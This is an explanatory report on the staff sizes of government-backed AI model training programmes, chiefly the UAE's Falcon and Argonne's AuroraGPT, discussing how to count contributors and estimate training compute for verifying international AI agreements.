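# Team sizes of government and sovereign AI model training programmes

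## Who is counted in a state training programme

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained most of the well-known ones, but governments have also trained them. A state-backed programme is a model training effort that a government runs, owns or mainly pays for. A sovereign model is one that a country trains or commissions to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Most state-backed programmes are public. A covert programme would be one that a state hides from other states or from inspectors.

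Published team sizes vary widely. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of models from the United Arab Emirates, lists fourteen authors. Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors to Gemini, a commercial model, according to a count by Baker, Kulp and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The gap is partly due to real differences in the work and partly due to who counted the contributors and how.

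The number of people in a training programme matters to anyone enforcing a future treaty on AI, because looking for chips and electricity use may not be enough to find a hidden one. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, inspectors could not fully rule out a deliberately hidden site even at 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one of the larger size would be difficult. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) Inspectors can also get evidence from people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to gain confidence that there is no secret development, and Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices". Inspectors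 who expect a hidden programme to involve two thousand people will search differently from those who expect forty, and should draw a different conclusion if they hear nothing.

### Four ways a state gets a model

A state can found a research institute and employ the team directly, as the Emirati government did with the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which built Falcon. It can also use a national laboratory, a public research centre that already has scientists and supercomputers, as the United States has done with AuroraGPT. Most people at such a laboratory have other work, so the laboratory's size is a poor guide to the size of the model team.

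In a public consortium, universities and a public computing centre pool their people and machines. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model built this way by the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Doctoral students tend to do much of the work in university projects, and they may not appear in staff statistics. The state's remaining option is to fund a company through a contract or subsidy, or to give it free time on public computers, in which case the company employs the team.

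Real programmes mix these arrangements, as Falcon did. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) sign *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* as "the Falcon LLM team", but five of the nine list their employer as LightOn, a French company. Those five include all three people whom the main Falcon paper, published later that year, credits with pretraining. The later paper lists everyone under the institute's name, perhaps because some of them had changed employer or because the institute printed one address for all. Either way, a count of only the institute's own employees in mid-2023 might have missed the people who ran the training.

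### The jobs in a training run

Staff begin by gathering text, mostly from public copies of the web, and discard most of it. For Falcon, Penedo and colleagues blocked unwanted sites, extracted the main text of each page, kept only the English, removed spam and repetitive pages, and then deleted duplicates. These steps removed nearly 90% of the original documents. The team avoided choosing sources by hand because that takes so much labour, and still ended up with five trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A larger dataset therefore mostly requires more computer time, not necessarily a larger data team.

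Other engineers write or adapt the training software, which splits one model across thousands of chips and synchronises them. Falcon's engineers wrote their own. They started work on their tools in August 2022 and began training in December. The Apertus team extended Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had already made public.

Before committing the full budget, researchers run small tests called ablations, in which they train miniature models and change one ingredient at a time to see what helps. Falcon's test models had one to three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and took between a night and a few days to train on 32 to 64 Nvidia A100 chips. This stage needs few machines but much judgement. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the design changes they tested this way made training 30 to 40% more efficient at small scale.

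Pretraining comes next. In this long first stage of training, the full-sized model learns to predict text. The process is almost entirely automated, but somebody has to watch the error curve and decide when to intervene. Partway through the smaller Apertus model's run, for instance, the team switched to a less precise number format, which made training about 26% faster. After another 300 billion tokens the error rose, so they switched back.

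Large training runs also need people to operate the hardware. Falcon and Apertus each used up to 4,096 chips at once, and a cluster of that size needs staff to keep it running, replace broken parts and restart the job. Whether these people appear in a published list depends mostly on who owns the machines. Apertus ran on a public supercomputer, and its report names the centre's staff. Falcon ran on Amazon's cloud, and its authors thank the Amazon team in the acknowledgements. Baker and colleagues observe that OpenAI's list for GPT-4 seems to leave out the Microsoft engineers who maintained its hardware.

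Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. Staff collect or write example answers, train the model on them, and then train it further to give answers that people or other models rate highly. The amount of work varies widely. The Apertus team prepared material in 149 languages, whereas Almazrouei and colleagues mainly report on pretraining and leave most refinement to later work, which is partly why their list of names is short. Evaluation, the testing of the model on standard tasks, goes on throughout. Management covers the budget, access to scarce chips, legal advice and the decision to release the model.

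Adding up the names under each heading of a job list overcounts a small team, because the same people do most of the jobs. Daniel Hesslow, one of Falcon's three pretraining engineers, appears under eight headings.

### Five ways to count the people

Suppose a state institute with 200 employees spends one year training a model. Twenty people work on it full-time. Another sixty, from inside and outside the institute, each spend a tenth of their year on it. For example, a linguist checks some data, a professor advises, and a student runs a few tests. The technical report names all eighty, but not the sixteen technicians at the institute's computing centre who each spend a quarter of their time keeping the machines running. The arithmetic is typical, but the numbers are invented and aren't an estimate of what a real programme needs.

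| Count | Whom or what it covers | Invented programme |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | People whose main job, for months, is building and training the model | 20 |
| Listed contributors | Everyone the technical report names, including part-time helpers and advisers | 80 |
| Full-time equivalents | Working time: one unit is one person's full working time for a year, or the same amount shared among several people | 30 |
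| Institutional headcount | Everyone the institute employs, whatever they work on | 200 |
| Knowing circle | People who know that a covert programme exists and what it is for | 45, if the state hid it |

The full-time equivalents come to 20 for the core team, 6 for the sixty helpers and 4 for the technicians, a total of 30. If the same work had taken two years at half the pace, the total would still be 30, so it measures effort rather than the number of people who took part. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research staff, separates headcount from full-time equivalents for this kind of reason. It also separates an organisation's own employees from external staff, which would have helped in counting Falcon's team.

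The knowing circle has to be estimated differently, because it depends on what people have been told. If the invented programme were secret, all twenty core staff would know about it. Most of the helpers could do their part under some innocent description, so perhaps eight of them would know, along with two of the technicians. The officials who ordered the work and the security officers who guard it might add another fifteen people, none of whom appears in any other count, for a total of 45. A state could shrink the circle by telling people less, but this would hinder the work somewhat and would not reduce the labour the model takes.

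The same programme can truthfully report 20 people or 200, depending on whom it counts. For GPT-4, Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors and 287 contributors in all. They warn that developers don't define these categories consistently, and that the lists probably omit data-centre workers and suppliers' staff who might also notice a violation.

Arms control offers a better model for counting staff. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states declare the staff of their biological defence facilities. The United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) includes in the total anyone on a full-time contract of more than six months. States divide the total into military and civilian staff, and again into scientists, engineers, technicians and support workers. They give an approximate number of contractors separately. Where a facility also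 does other work, they report only the biological defence part. A similar rule would matter a good deal for a supercomputing centre, where the same technicians may support language model training and weather forecasting during one shift.

### Why a team size needs a compute figure and a date

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For the most common design of language model, two published figures give a good estimate:

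C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The chips use about two (one multiplication and one addition) to run the model forwards and make a prediction, then about four to work backwards and find out how to adjust every parameter. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which writes it as C ≈ 6NBS, where N is the number of parameters, B the batch size and S the number of training steps, so BS is the number of tokens. The 2020 version excluded the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position, while other researchers count them all. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference, which hardly matters for models with tens of billions of parameters. In designs that use only some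 of their parameters for each token, P should be the number in use.

Some papers give compute in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day:

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

The formula closely matches the reported compute for Falcon-180B, the largest Falcon model. Almazrouei and colleagues report 43,500 petaflop/s-days, or 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.78 × 10^24. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24. The Apertus team's own operation-by-operation count is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. An error of that size matters little when the models being compared differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

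Where nobody has published a model's parameters or training tokens, its training compute can be estimated from the chips used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) help developers work out their duties under the EU's AI Act, some of which depend on compute. Developers may multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. They may use this method or one based on parameters and tokens, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They may also leave out exploratory research that improves a model only through what the staff learn from it. The people who ran these small experiments belong in a count of the team, but the computing they used may be missing from the compute figure next to it.

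A team size can mislead badly if it is given without the compute used. Falcon-7B and Falcon-180B have the same fourteen authors, but the larger model took sixty times as much compute. It would be wrong to infer that sixty times the compute needs sixty times the people, and nearly as wrong to infer that fourteen people could manage any amount of compute.

The date of a headcount matters because a model of a given capability becomes easier to train over time. In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues described Falcon-180B as one of the three best language models in the world, which made it a frontier model, or one of the most capable of its day, but it no longer is. Its training run used up to 4,096 A100 chips, while 1,000 of the newer H100s, at half their peak speed, could perform the same number of operations in about 88 days. A later team can also start from public software and cleaned datasets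 that earlier teams had to build for themselves. Baker and colleagues expected that AI systems able to do software engineering and AI research could reduce the staff a developer needs, though they thought some people would remain to lead organisations, maintain data centres and oversee the systems. An inspector who relies on a 2023 headcount in a later year may well overestimate the staff required.

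## Falcon: the team at the UAE's state institute

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body in Abu Dhabi. It is separate from the organisations behind Jais and K2, two other state-backed model families from the UAE. In 2023 its largest model, Falcon-180B, performed nearly as well as the best commercial systems. The paper about the model has fourteen authors and lists what each of them did. The list shows how a small state team divided the work, but it leaves out many people, and the busiest people on it worked for a French company.

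### Fourteen people and thirteen tasks

Almazrouei and colleagues divide the project into thirteen tasks and name the people who worked on each. "Curated data" means text from chosen sources such as books and online discussions. "Hardware correctness" means finding chips that give wrong answers, and "inference" means running the finished model. The "data tests" and "architecture tests" are ablations.

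The table rearranges the list by person. For nine people, the employer comes from Penedo and colleagues' mid-2023 paper on the training data. The other five appear only in the main paper, which lists the institute as everyone's affiliation.

| Person | Employer | Tasks | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julien Launay | LightOn | 8 | Hardware correctness, pretraining, data tests, architecture tests, fine-tuning, evaluation, paper writing, leadership |
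| Daniel Hesslow | LightOn | 8 | Training software, inference, hardware correctness, pretraining, data tests, architecture tests, evaluation, paper writing |
| Baptiste Pannier | LightOn | 7 | Training software, inference, hardware correctness, pretraining, architecture tests, fine-tuning (long texts), paper writing |
| Quentin Malartic | TII | 6 | Web data (quality), curated data, data tests (filters), architecture tests (training objectives), fine-tuning, evaluation |
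| Alessandro Cappelli | LightOn | 5 | Web data, curated data, data tests, fine-tuning, paper writing |
| Guilherme Penedo | LightOn | 4 | Web data, inference (deployment), infrastructure, fine-tuning (human evaluation) |
| Etienne Goffinet | TII | 4 | Curated data (code), infrastructure, architecture tests, fine-tuning (code) |
| Ruxandra Cojocaru | TII | 3 | Web data (multilingual), curated data, data tests (order of the training text) |
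| Ebtesam Almazrouei | TII | 2 | Paper writing, leadership |
| Hamza Alobeidli | TII | 1 | Web data |
| Abdulaziz Alshamsi | TII | 1 | Curated data (books) |
| Daniele Mazzotta | TII | 1 | Infrastructure |
| Badreddine Noune | TII | 1 | Architecture tests (optimisers) |
| Mérouane Debbah | TII | 1 | Leadership |

Launay, Hesslow and Pannier fill 23 of the 52 places across the thirteen tasks. Pannier and Hesslow wrote the software that spread the training across thousands of chips. All three ran the pretraining and looked for faulty hardware. Nobody else worked on those three tasks, so losing one or two people could have stopped the project.

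Data preparation took more people, seven of the fourteen. Five worked on the curated sources, which supplied only about a sixth of the training text, and five on the web text that made up the rest; three of the seven did both. The team rebuilt each curated collection from scratch and adjusted its filters by hand, reading samples of what the filters kept and rejected.

The list gives no working hours, so it allows only a rough estimate of the core team. Eight people have three or more tasks, and Falcon was very probably their main job. The other six are harder to judge. Debbah, for example, was chief researcher of a whole research centre, while Alobeidli may have spent the entire year on web data. The core team therefore had between eight and fourteen members. If they worked full-time from August 2022, when development of the tools began, until the end of June 2023, the latest training could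 have finished, the total is between 7 and 13 full-time equivalents, counting only the people on the list.

### Running 4,096 chips

The compute formula gives a figure close to the 43,500 petaflop/s-days (3.76 × 10^24 FLOP) that Almazrouei and colleagues report for Falcon-180B. It also gives 729 petaflop/s-days for Falcon-7B, where they report 730, and 2,778 for Falcon-40B, where they report 2,800. They may well have used the same formula, in which case the match confirms only their arithmetic.

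The chips and the calendar provide a more independent check. In late 2022 the team's software reached 166 trillion operations a second on each chip while training a test model of 147 billion parameters, according to Almazrouei, in *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, a post on Amazon's website. At that speed, 4,096 A100 chips would have finished Falcon-180B in about two months:

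3.76 × 10^24 ÷ (4,096 × 1.66 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 64 days

Training started in December 2022 and ended in the first half of 2023, so the team had up to seven months. It needed some of the extra time because the speed test used only 256 chips, and larger clusters usually run less efficiently. The cluster also grew in stages. Shortly before 7 June 2023, Almazrouei put it at 3,136 chips, and training on that many would take 84 days at the same speed per chip. The reported compute is still quite plausible.

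Together, 4,096 chips accumulate more than eleven years of use in a day, so breakdowns were common. Most came from A100s with damaged memory. When a damaged chip produced no error message, somebody had to find it with manual tests. The team wrote a check that made every chip do large multiplications before each start, and another that looked for impossible values during training. When the model's error rate jumped, the engineers went back to the last copy saved before the jump and skipped the next billion tokens.

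The Falcon team automated much of the supervision of training. Almazrouei describes a tool that packaged the code and launched a training job with one command, a program that monitored the jobs and intervened when necessary, and alarms that shut down the cluster if it was idle. This partly explains how three people could be responsible for pretraining.

Amazon's staff also did a large share of the work. The institute rented its chips through SageMaker, a managed service that assembles a cluster for each job, charges by the second and releases the machines afterwards. Amazon handled the buildings, power and repairs. The institute's team didn't run file servers, which are costly and hard to maintain, because the chips could read the training text directly from Amazon's storage service.

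Renting created some work too. Amazon doesn't tell customers how its machines are connected, so the team wrote software to measure the links between them and decide which machine should do what. After every restart the job ran on a new, anonymous selection of machines, so the engineers couldn't keep a record of the bad ones. But renting must have saved the institute far more work than it created. A state that trained a similar model in its own data centre would have to add those technicians to the fourteen.

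### The people outside the list

In their acknowledgements, Almazrouei and colleagues single out one member of Amazon's team, Olivier Cruchant, a specialist in France who helped customers design machine learning systems. Cruchant and Will Badr, who was based in Dubai and managed similar specialists, wrote the post on Amazon's website with Almazrouei. Neither document gives the names or number of the technicians who replaced the broken machines.

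The paper also thanks eight outside researchers for discussions. One was Tri Dao, lead author of FlashAttention, a published method for doing a central step of the model's computation with less memory. Falcon's engineers wrote their own version and call it the main reason for their gains in training speed. Dao wasn't a member of the team, but without published research like his the institute would have needed more people or more chips.

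Fifteen annotators scored answers from several versions of Falcon-40B to 250 prompts, without knowing which version produced which answer. Almazrouei and colleagues don't identify the annotators, and some may have been institute staff or authors. The task required much less labour than collecting enough human ratings to train a commercial chatbot.

The list includes almost no administrators. Almazrouei and Debbah appear under leadership, but there is no heading for finance, purchasing or legal advice. The institute certainly used some of these services. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) announces a special licence for Falcon-180B, adapted from a standard open-source one, which would have needed legal drafting. The same announcement quotes Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of the research council above the institute. Officials at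 that level wouldn't appear in a technical paper, but they would be among the people who knew about a covert programme.

*AlGhafa Evaluation Benchmark for Arabic Language Models* (Almazrouei, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2023) presented a set of tests for models that work in Arabic. Eight of its twelve authors are also on Falcon's author list. Including the other four, at least 18 people published on Falcon or this closely related project in 2023.

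### What the institute learned from Noor

Some of the preparation for Falcon took place before August 2022. In April 2022 the institute announced Noor, an Arabic language model with 10 billion parameters. Zawya (2023), a business news site, reports that the unit behind Noor went on to build Falcon-40B.

The staffing figure for Noor comes from its developers' calculation of their carbon emissions. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) estimated the electricity used by staff laptops by assuming that six research scientists worked full-time for six months, three in France and three in the UAE. That equals three full-time equivalents over a year, not counting managers and support staff.

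The number of names on the Noor paper is a poor measure of team size. Only one of its five authors, Launay, gives a French employer, so at least two of the three scientists in France seem to be missing. Two of the authors at the institute, Imad Lakim and Ibrahim Abu Alhaol, aren't on the Falcon list, although their work on Noor presumably helped the unit prepare for the larger model.

Noor was a much smaller project. Lakim and colleagues planned versions of up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest needed 135 petaflop/s-days of compute, while Falcon-180B took about 320 times as much. They used a supercomputer in Luxembourg for early experiments and the smallest model, and the institute's own cluster in the UAE for the others. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) reports a training system of 128 A100s.

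The project also trained staff. Four scientists made three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi for workshops and planning sessions. Alshamsi, then a doctoral student at the institute, said in the launch announcement that the workshops had taught the staff new concepts and tools. Alshamsi later prepared the books for Falcon's training data. A count that began in August 2022 would include that work but leave out the time others had spent teaching.

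### The French connection

The 2022 announcement names LightOn, a Paris company, as the institute's partner on Noor. The Zawya report and the institute's announcement of Falcon-180B mention no partner, but the cooperation had clearly continued. The five LightOn employees in the table fill 32 of the 52 places on Falcon's task list, and at least one of them worked on each task. Only LightOn employees are named for four of the tasks: training software, inference, hardware correctness and pretraining.

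These figures show that the institute relied on LightOn's people for the most specialised parts of the work. Its own staff were concentrated in data, experiments, infrastructure and management. The figures count places rather than hours, so they don't prove that LightOn's people did 60% of the work.

It isn't clear who employed each person at each point. A short National Cryptologic Foundation biography, *Julien Launay*, lists him at LightOn from 2019 to 2023 and at the institute from 2022 to 2023, where he led the development of Falcon-180B. The overlap suggests a secondment or a joint post. Pannier says in a conference biography, *Baptiste Pannier*, that he joined LightOn in 2021 to help it build larger language models and then worked on Falcon's training software. He doesn't mention the institute as an employer. Some of the five may have worked on Falcon through LightOn, with the company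 as a contractor, and others may have moved onto the institute's payroll.

The three pretraining engineers, Launay, Hesslow and Pannier, left soon afterwards. Kahn (2024) reports in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup* that they moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, and then founded Adaptive, which helps businesses adjust language models to their own needs. By March 2024, Adaptive had nine employees and had raised $20 million.

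The company's three founders were indispensable to the training run, but they were three of fourteen authors, and neither Malartic nor Cojocaru, who did much of the data work, was a founder. Kahn therefore oversimplifies when he calls the founders "the team that built" Falcon, as do the institute's announcements when they credit its own unit.

An inspector would probably have learned more about this programme from company records, travel between Paris and Abu Dhabi, and later biographies than from the institute's staff register.

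### Smaller models and new names

The institute kept training models after the three engineers left, but it hasn't announced a successor as large as Falcon-180B. *Falcon 3*, released at the end of 2024, was much smaller. *PoETa v2* (2025), a study that tested language models in Portuguese, lists versions with 1, 3, 7 and 10 billion parameters, each trained on 14 trillion tokens.

That token count may be too high for some of them. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), on a research competition that required every team to use the 10-billion version, puts that model's training at two trillion tokens. This figure may cover only a final stage. By the formula, the 10-billion model took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP at the higher token count and 1.2 × 10^23 at the lower. Even the higher result is less than a quarter of the compute for Falcon-180B.

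*Falcon-H1* followed in 2025, and its largest version has 34 billion parameters. A smaller model can still take nearly as much computation to train, because developers now train small models on far more text. If this version had been trained on 14 trillion tokens, it would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, three-quarters of what Falcon-180B took.

The 2026 models are smaller again. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a version designed to reason through problems at length, has 7.6 billion parameters. In October the institute released Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model specialising in the Emirati dialect, according to the newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026).

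Cloud companies continued to provide much of the labour. The institute began training its next generation of models on Google's cloud in 2024. In *TII*, a Google Cloud customer story, research director Hakim Hacid says Google's staff "are there to help at any time", whether with the training environment or a change to the code. The story is advertising, so its praise counts for little, but it does show that Google's engineers dealt with problems that an institute with its own machines would have to solve itself. The institute now controls its clusters more directly than a managed service would allow, and its own engineers probably do more of the operating work than they did in 2023.

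It is harder to establish whether the team grew. *AllMem* (2026), a paper about processing long texts, cites the *Falcon-H1* report with ten named authors and "et al.", so the report had more than ten. None of those ten was among the fourteen of 2023, although some of the fourteen may be among the authors not named. Alsuwaidi's announcement, *Falcon-Emirati* (2026), lists three more people among its authors, one of whom, Maitha Alhammadi, had worked on the Arabic tests in 2023. *Introducing Falcon ASR* (2026), which presents a speech recognition model, is by Muneer, Saraf, Gundluru and at least three co-authors, including Hacid, who is also one of the ten named for *Falcon-H1*.

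Together these three projects name at least 19 different people, compared with at least 18 for Falcon and the Arabic tests in 2023. The recent total covers two years, during which some people may have left. The totals rule out a collapse in staff after the LightOn engineers left, but they can't be used to measure growth.

The range of work suggests a larger team. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that the institute launched three models at once in October 2026, and Google Cloud describes a Falcon family that now covers images, audio and video as well as text. The institute has moved to smaller models and has probably added people, dividing them among more projects, so any single recent model may have involved only some of them.

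The institute's total headcount would not help much in estimating the size of the Falcon team, because most employees may have had nothing to do with Falcon. Google Cloud describes the AI centre as one of nine research centres. The others work on subjects such as security, quantum computing and robotics. Google Cloud gives no staff number for either the AI centre or the institute.

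## AuroraGPT and the United States national laboratories

Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre outside Chicago, had 3,900 employees and about 1,000 students in 2024 (Stevens, 2024, *ANL History and the Big Picture AI Landscape*). Very few work on AuroraGPT, the laboratory's project to train language models for science on its Aurora supercomputer. AuroraGPT has more named leaders than the Falcon paper has authors, but its main model used about a forty-fifth as much training compute as Falcon-180B.

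### Eighteen leaders with other jobs

Argonne started the project in March 2024 and divided it into eight working groups led by its own scientists, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview*. Thakur (2025) says in the conference talk *AuroraGPT* that the laboratory's internal research budget funds the project. Argonne has not published a headcount, a list of members or a figure for full-time equivalents, so any count has to start from the names in talks and on staff pages.

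*AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025), a later talk with the same title, lists the leaders of each group. The last column of the table shows which of these leaders also appear in the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a slide deck about a newer AI consortium of national laboratories.

| Working group | Leaders, December 2025 | Also in ModCon, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Rick Stevens, Ian Foster, Rinku Gupta, Mike Papka, Arvind Ramanathan, Fangfang Xia | Stevens, Foster, Gupta, Xia |
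| Data | Ian Foster, Robert Underwood | Foster, Underwood |
| Training | Venkat Vishwanath, Sam Foreman | None |
| Evaluation | Franck Cappello, Sandeep Madireddy, Bo Li | Cappello, Madireddy |
| Post-training | Eliu Huerta, Azton Wells | None |
| Inference | Rajeev Thakur | Thakur |
| Communications | Charlie Catlett, David Martin | Catlett |
| Distribution | Brad Ullrich | None |

Foster leads in two groups, so the 19 posts belong to 18 people. Nine of the 18 had a role in ModCon by April 2026. (A David Martin appears there too, but with an address at another laboratory, so this may be someone else.)

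Some leaders had other duties from the start. Stevens headed Argonne's computing, environment and life sciences branch. *AuroraGPT* (Foster, 2024) lists the University of Chicago as Foster's second employer and Papka as the contact at another university. Foreman also worked on a weather model and a system for designing proteins. At least 11 of the 18 therefore had other work, and the other seven may have too.

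The people below the leaders are harder to find, but the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Staff Spotlights* mentions two. Varuni Sastry joined the pretraining team in 2024, set up its data processing and wrote parts of the training software. She also tested experimental AI chips. Murali Emani worked on AuroraGPT while co-leading the programme that tests those chips. Foreman credits a third person, Marieme Ngom, with writing the optimisers, the routines that adjust a model's parameters during training. Thakur presents a tool for extracting text from scientific papers as the data group's work. Eight of the tool's thirteen authors are neither leaders nor among these three people.

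That makes 29 named people, which is a minimum. If they spent an average of a quarter to half of their time on the project, the total would be 7 to 15 full-time equivalents, close to the range for Falcon. But that share of time is an assumption, and one or two full-time engineers may have done most of the training work.

### Training on Intel's chips

The group's main finished model, AuroraGPT-7B, has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives its compute:

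6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a third more than Falcon-7B needed. AuroraGPT-7B trained on only 64 of the 10,624 nodes, or linked computers, that make up Aurora, which *Aurora* (2025) describes as one of the most powerful computers ever built. Each node has six Intel graphics chips, and each chip has two halves, called tiles, which the training software treats as separate processors. The run therefore used 768 of Aurora's 127,488 tiles.

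Foster's talk includes the speed that Argonne's planners expected. They had measured about 180 trillion operations a second on each tile in a simple multiplication test, and assumed that language model training would reach 40% of that. At this speed the run would take less than three weeks:

8.4 × 10^22 ÷ (768 × 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 18 days

About 110 H100s running at half their peak speed could do the same. The real run probably took longer, since the planners' figure allows no time for breakdowns or restarts.

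Much of the labour went into making the software work. Most published training tools assume Nvidia chips, and Foreman lists new hardware, new software and a lack of support in existing tools among the project's main difficulties. The developers started from the design of Meta's published Llama 3 model and changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Intel's chips. They then chose the training data, tuned the code, and used early runs to find what made training unstable, according to *AuroraGPT*, a case study by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Aurora.

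Before each run, the software had to build an index of where every batch of text was stored. For 2 trillion tokens this took about an hour because the original code ran on one device at a time, and the delay recurred with every attempt to find a fault. The team rewrote the code to use many devices at once and cut the wait to two minutes. It also wrote converters so that other common tools could read its saved models.

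Falcon's team had Nvidia chips. A state that could not buy them would probably need more software engineers than Falcon's list suggests, at least for its first model.

### The machine's staff and Intel's engineers

Aurora would have its permanent staff even without AuroraGPT. One of them, Peter Upton, maintains the centre's code-hosting system, closes security holes, helps suppliers use Aurora and sometimes routes cables. This work benefits the language model and every other project on the machine. Upton belongs in the institutional headcount and contributes some fraction of a full-time equivalent, but he isn't a member of the model team. Sastry and Emani belong to both groups, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

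Intel's engineers form a third group. Emani worked with the company's software team to test and speed up Aurora's AI tools, and the team's improvements were for all of Aurora's users. Argonne does not say how many Intel engineers were involved.

Intel also trained language models on Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) has four authors, at an Intel laboratory in India. It describes a training library they wrote and five models they trained with it. Two of the models were trained on 4 trillion tokens each. Both use 1.3 billion parameters per token, so by the formula each took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and together they took about three-quarters of the compute of AuroraGPT-7B. The largest model has 220 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion per token. The researchers stopped training it at 100 billion tokens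 because they only wanted to show that the software could handle a model of that size.

Four authors could do this partly because they took their dataset, model design and most of their settings from the Allen Institute for AI, which had published all of them. They then checked their results against the institute's. They did no post-training, and other people kept Aurora running. Even so, their work suggests that the long list of AuroraGPT leaders reflects how a national laboratory organises research more than how many people a model of this size requires.

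### The trillion-parameter plan

Argonne originally had much larger models in mind. In November 2023 it helped launch the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of laboratories, universities and companies interested in very large models for science. Training one such model would require months of dedicated time on the largest machines and "large, multi-disciplinary, multi-institutional teams", according to the launch announcement, *New international consortium formed to create trustworthy and reliable generative AI models* (Business Wire, 2023).

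Foster's list of founding partners has 60 organisations, with a named contact at each, and Thakur's later list has more than 80. Neither number is a team size, because the consortium helps separate projects exchange methods and data, and a member such as Nvidia or the University of Tokyo may have contributed nobody to AuroraGPT.

In March 2024 Foster presented a planned series of models with 7, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters. The computing centre's case study gives a range of 8 billion to "400 billion or more", with each model to be trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The table compares these plans with the finished models. Its last column uses the planners' assumed speed and supposes that AuroraGPT had exclusive use of all of Aurora.

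| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on all of Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B, finished | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.5 hours |
| AuroraGPT-2B, finished | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.5 hours |
| Later goal | 400 billion | 2 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6 days |
| Original goal | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 15 days |
| Original goal, more data | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 months |

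The last row uses the 20 trillion tokens that the data group hoped to collect. A model on that scale would take about 1,400 times as much compute as AuroraGPT-7B.

The newest language model in Foreman's December 2025 talk was AuroraGPT-2B. It has fewer parameters than its predecessor but trained on more text, so it used the same amount of compute. The team ran it on 256 nodes and again on 520, and both runs were stable to the end. Argonne does not appear to have announced a larger AuroraGPT model since.

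Staff numbers alone don't explain the shortfall. Members of the same group have used almost the whole machine for other work. *AERIS* (2025) describes a weather model, with versions of up to 80 billion parameters, that Foreman and others tested on about 121,000 tiles. But that was a speed test, which is much shorter than a training run that lasts for months. Foreman reports that the network and file storage became unreliable at that scale, partly because other users were loading the same storage. AuroraGPT also had to compete with those users for computing time. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's summary of the project's computing award calls AuroraGPT an "ambitious pilot project", which is a fairer description of what the laboratory staffed and paid for than the consortium's name.

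### The Genesis Mission and ModCon

In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Genesis Mission has no single team building a single model, although politicians like to compare such plans to the Manhattan Project.

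Its main model-building body is ModCon, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which Stevens directs from Argonne. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million for the consortium in December 2025, out of $320 million in AI awards. The Department's slides from April 2026 list ModCon's staff by team. Counting each person once, there are about 100 people at fourteen laboratories. Another 20 or so are contacts for agreements with companies.

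Only 46 of the 100 people are on AI research and development teams. They build software for running AI agents, prepare data, test models, look for security weaknesses and keep scientific models up to date. Eight of them work on a model that reasons about text, images and other data together, the closest any of these teams comes to AuroraGPT's original purpose. The rest catalogue datasets, study how scientists use AI and manage the consortium. The slides don't list anyone's hours, and several people appear in two or three teams, so the full-time equivalent is probably well below 100.

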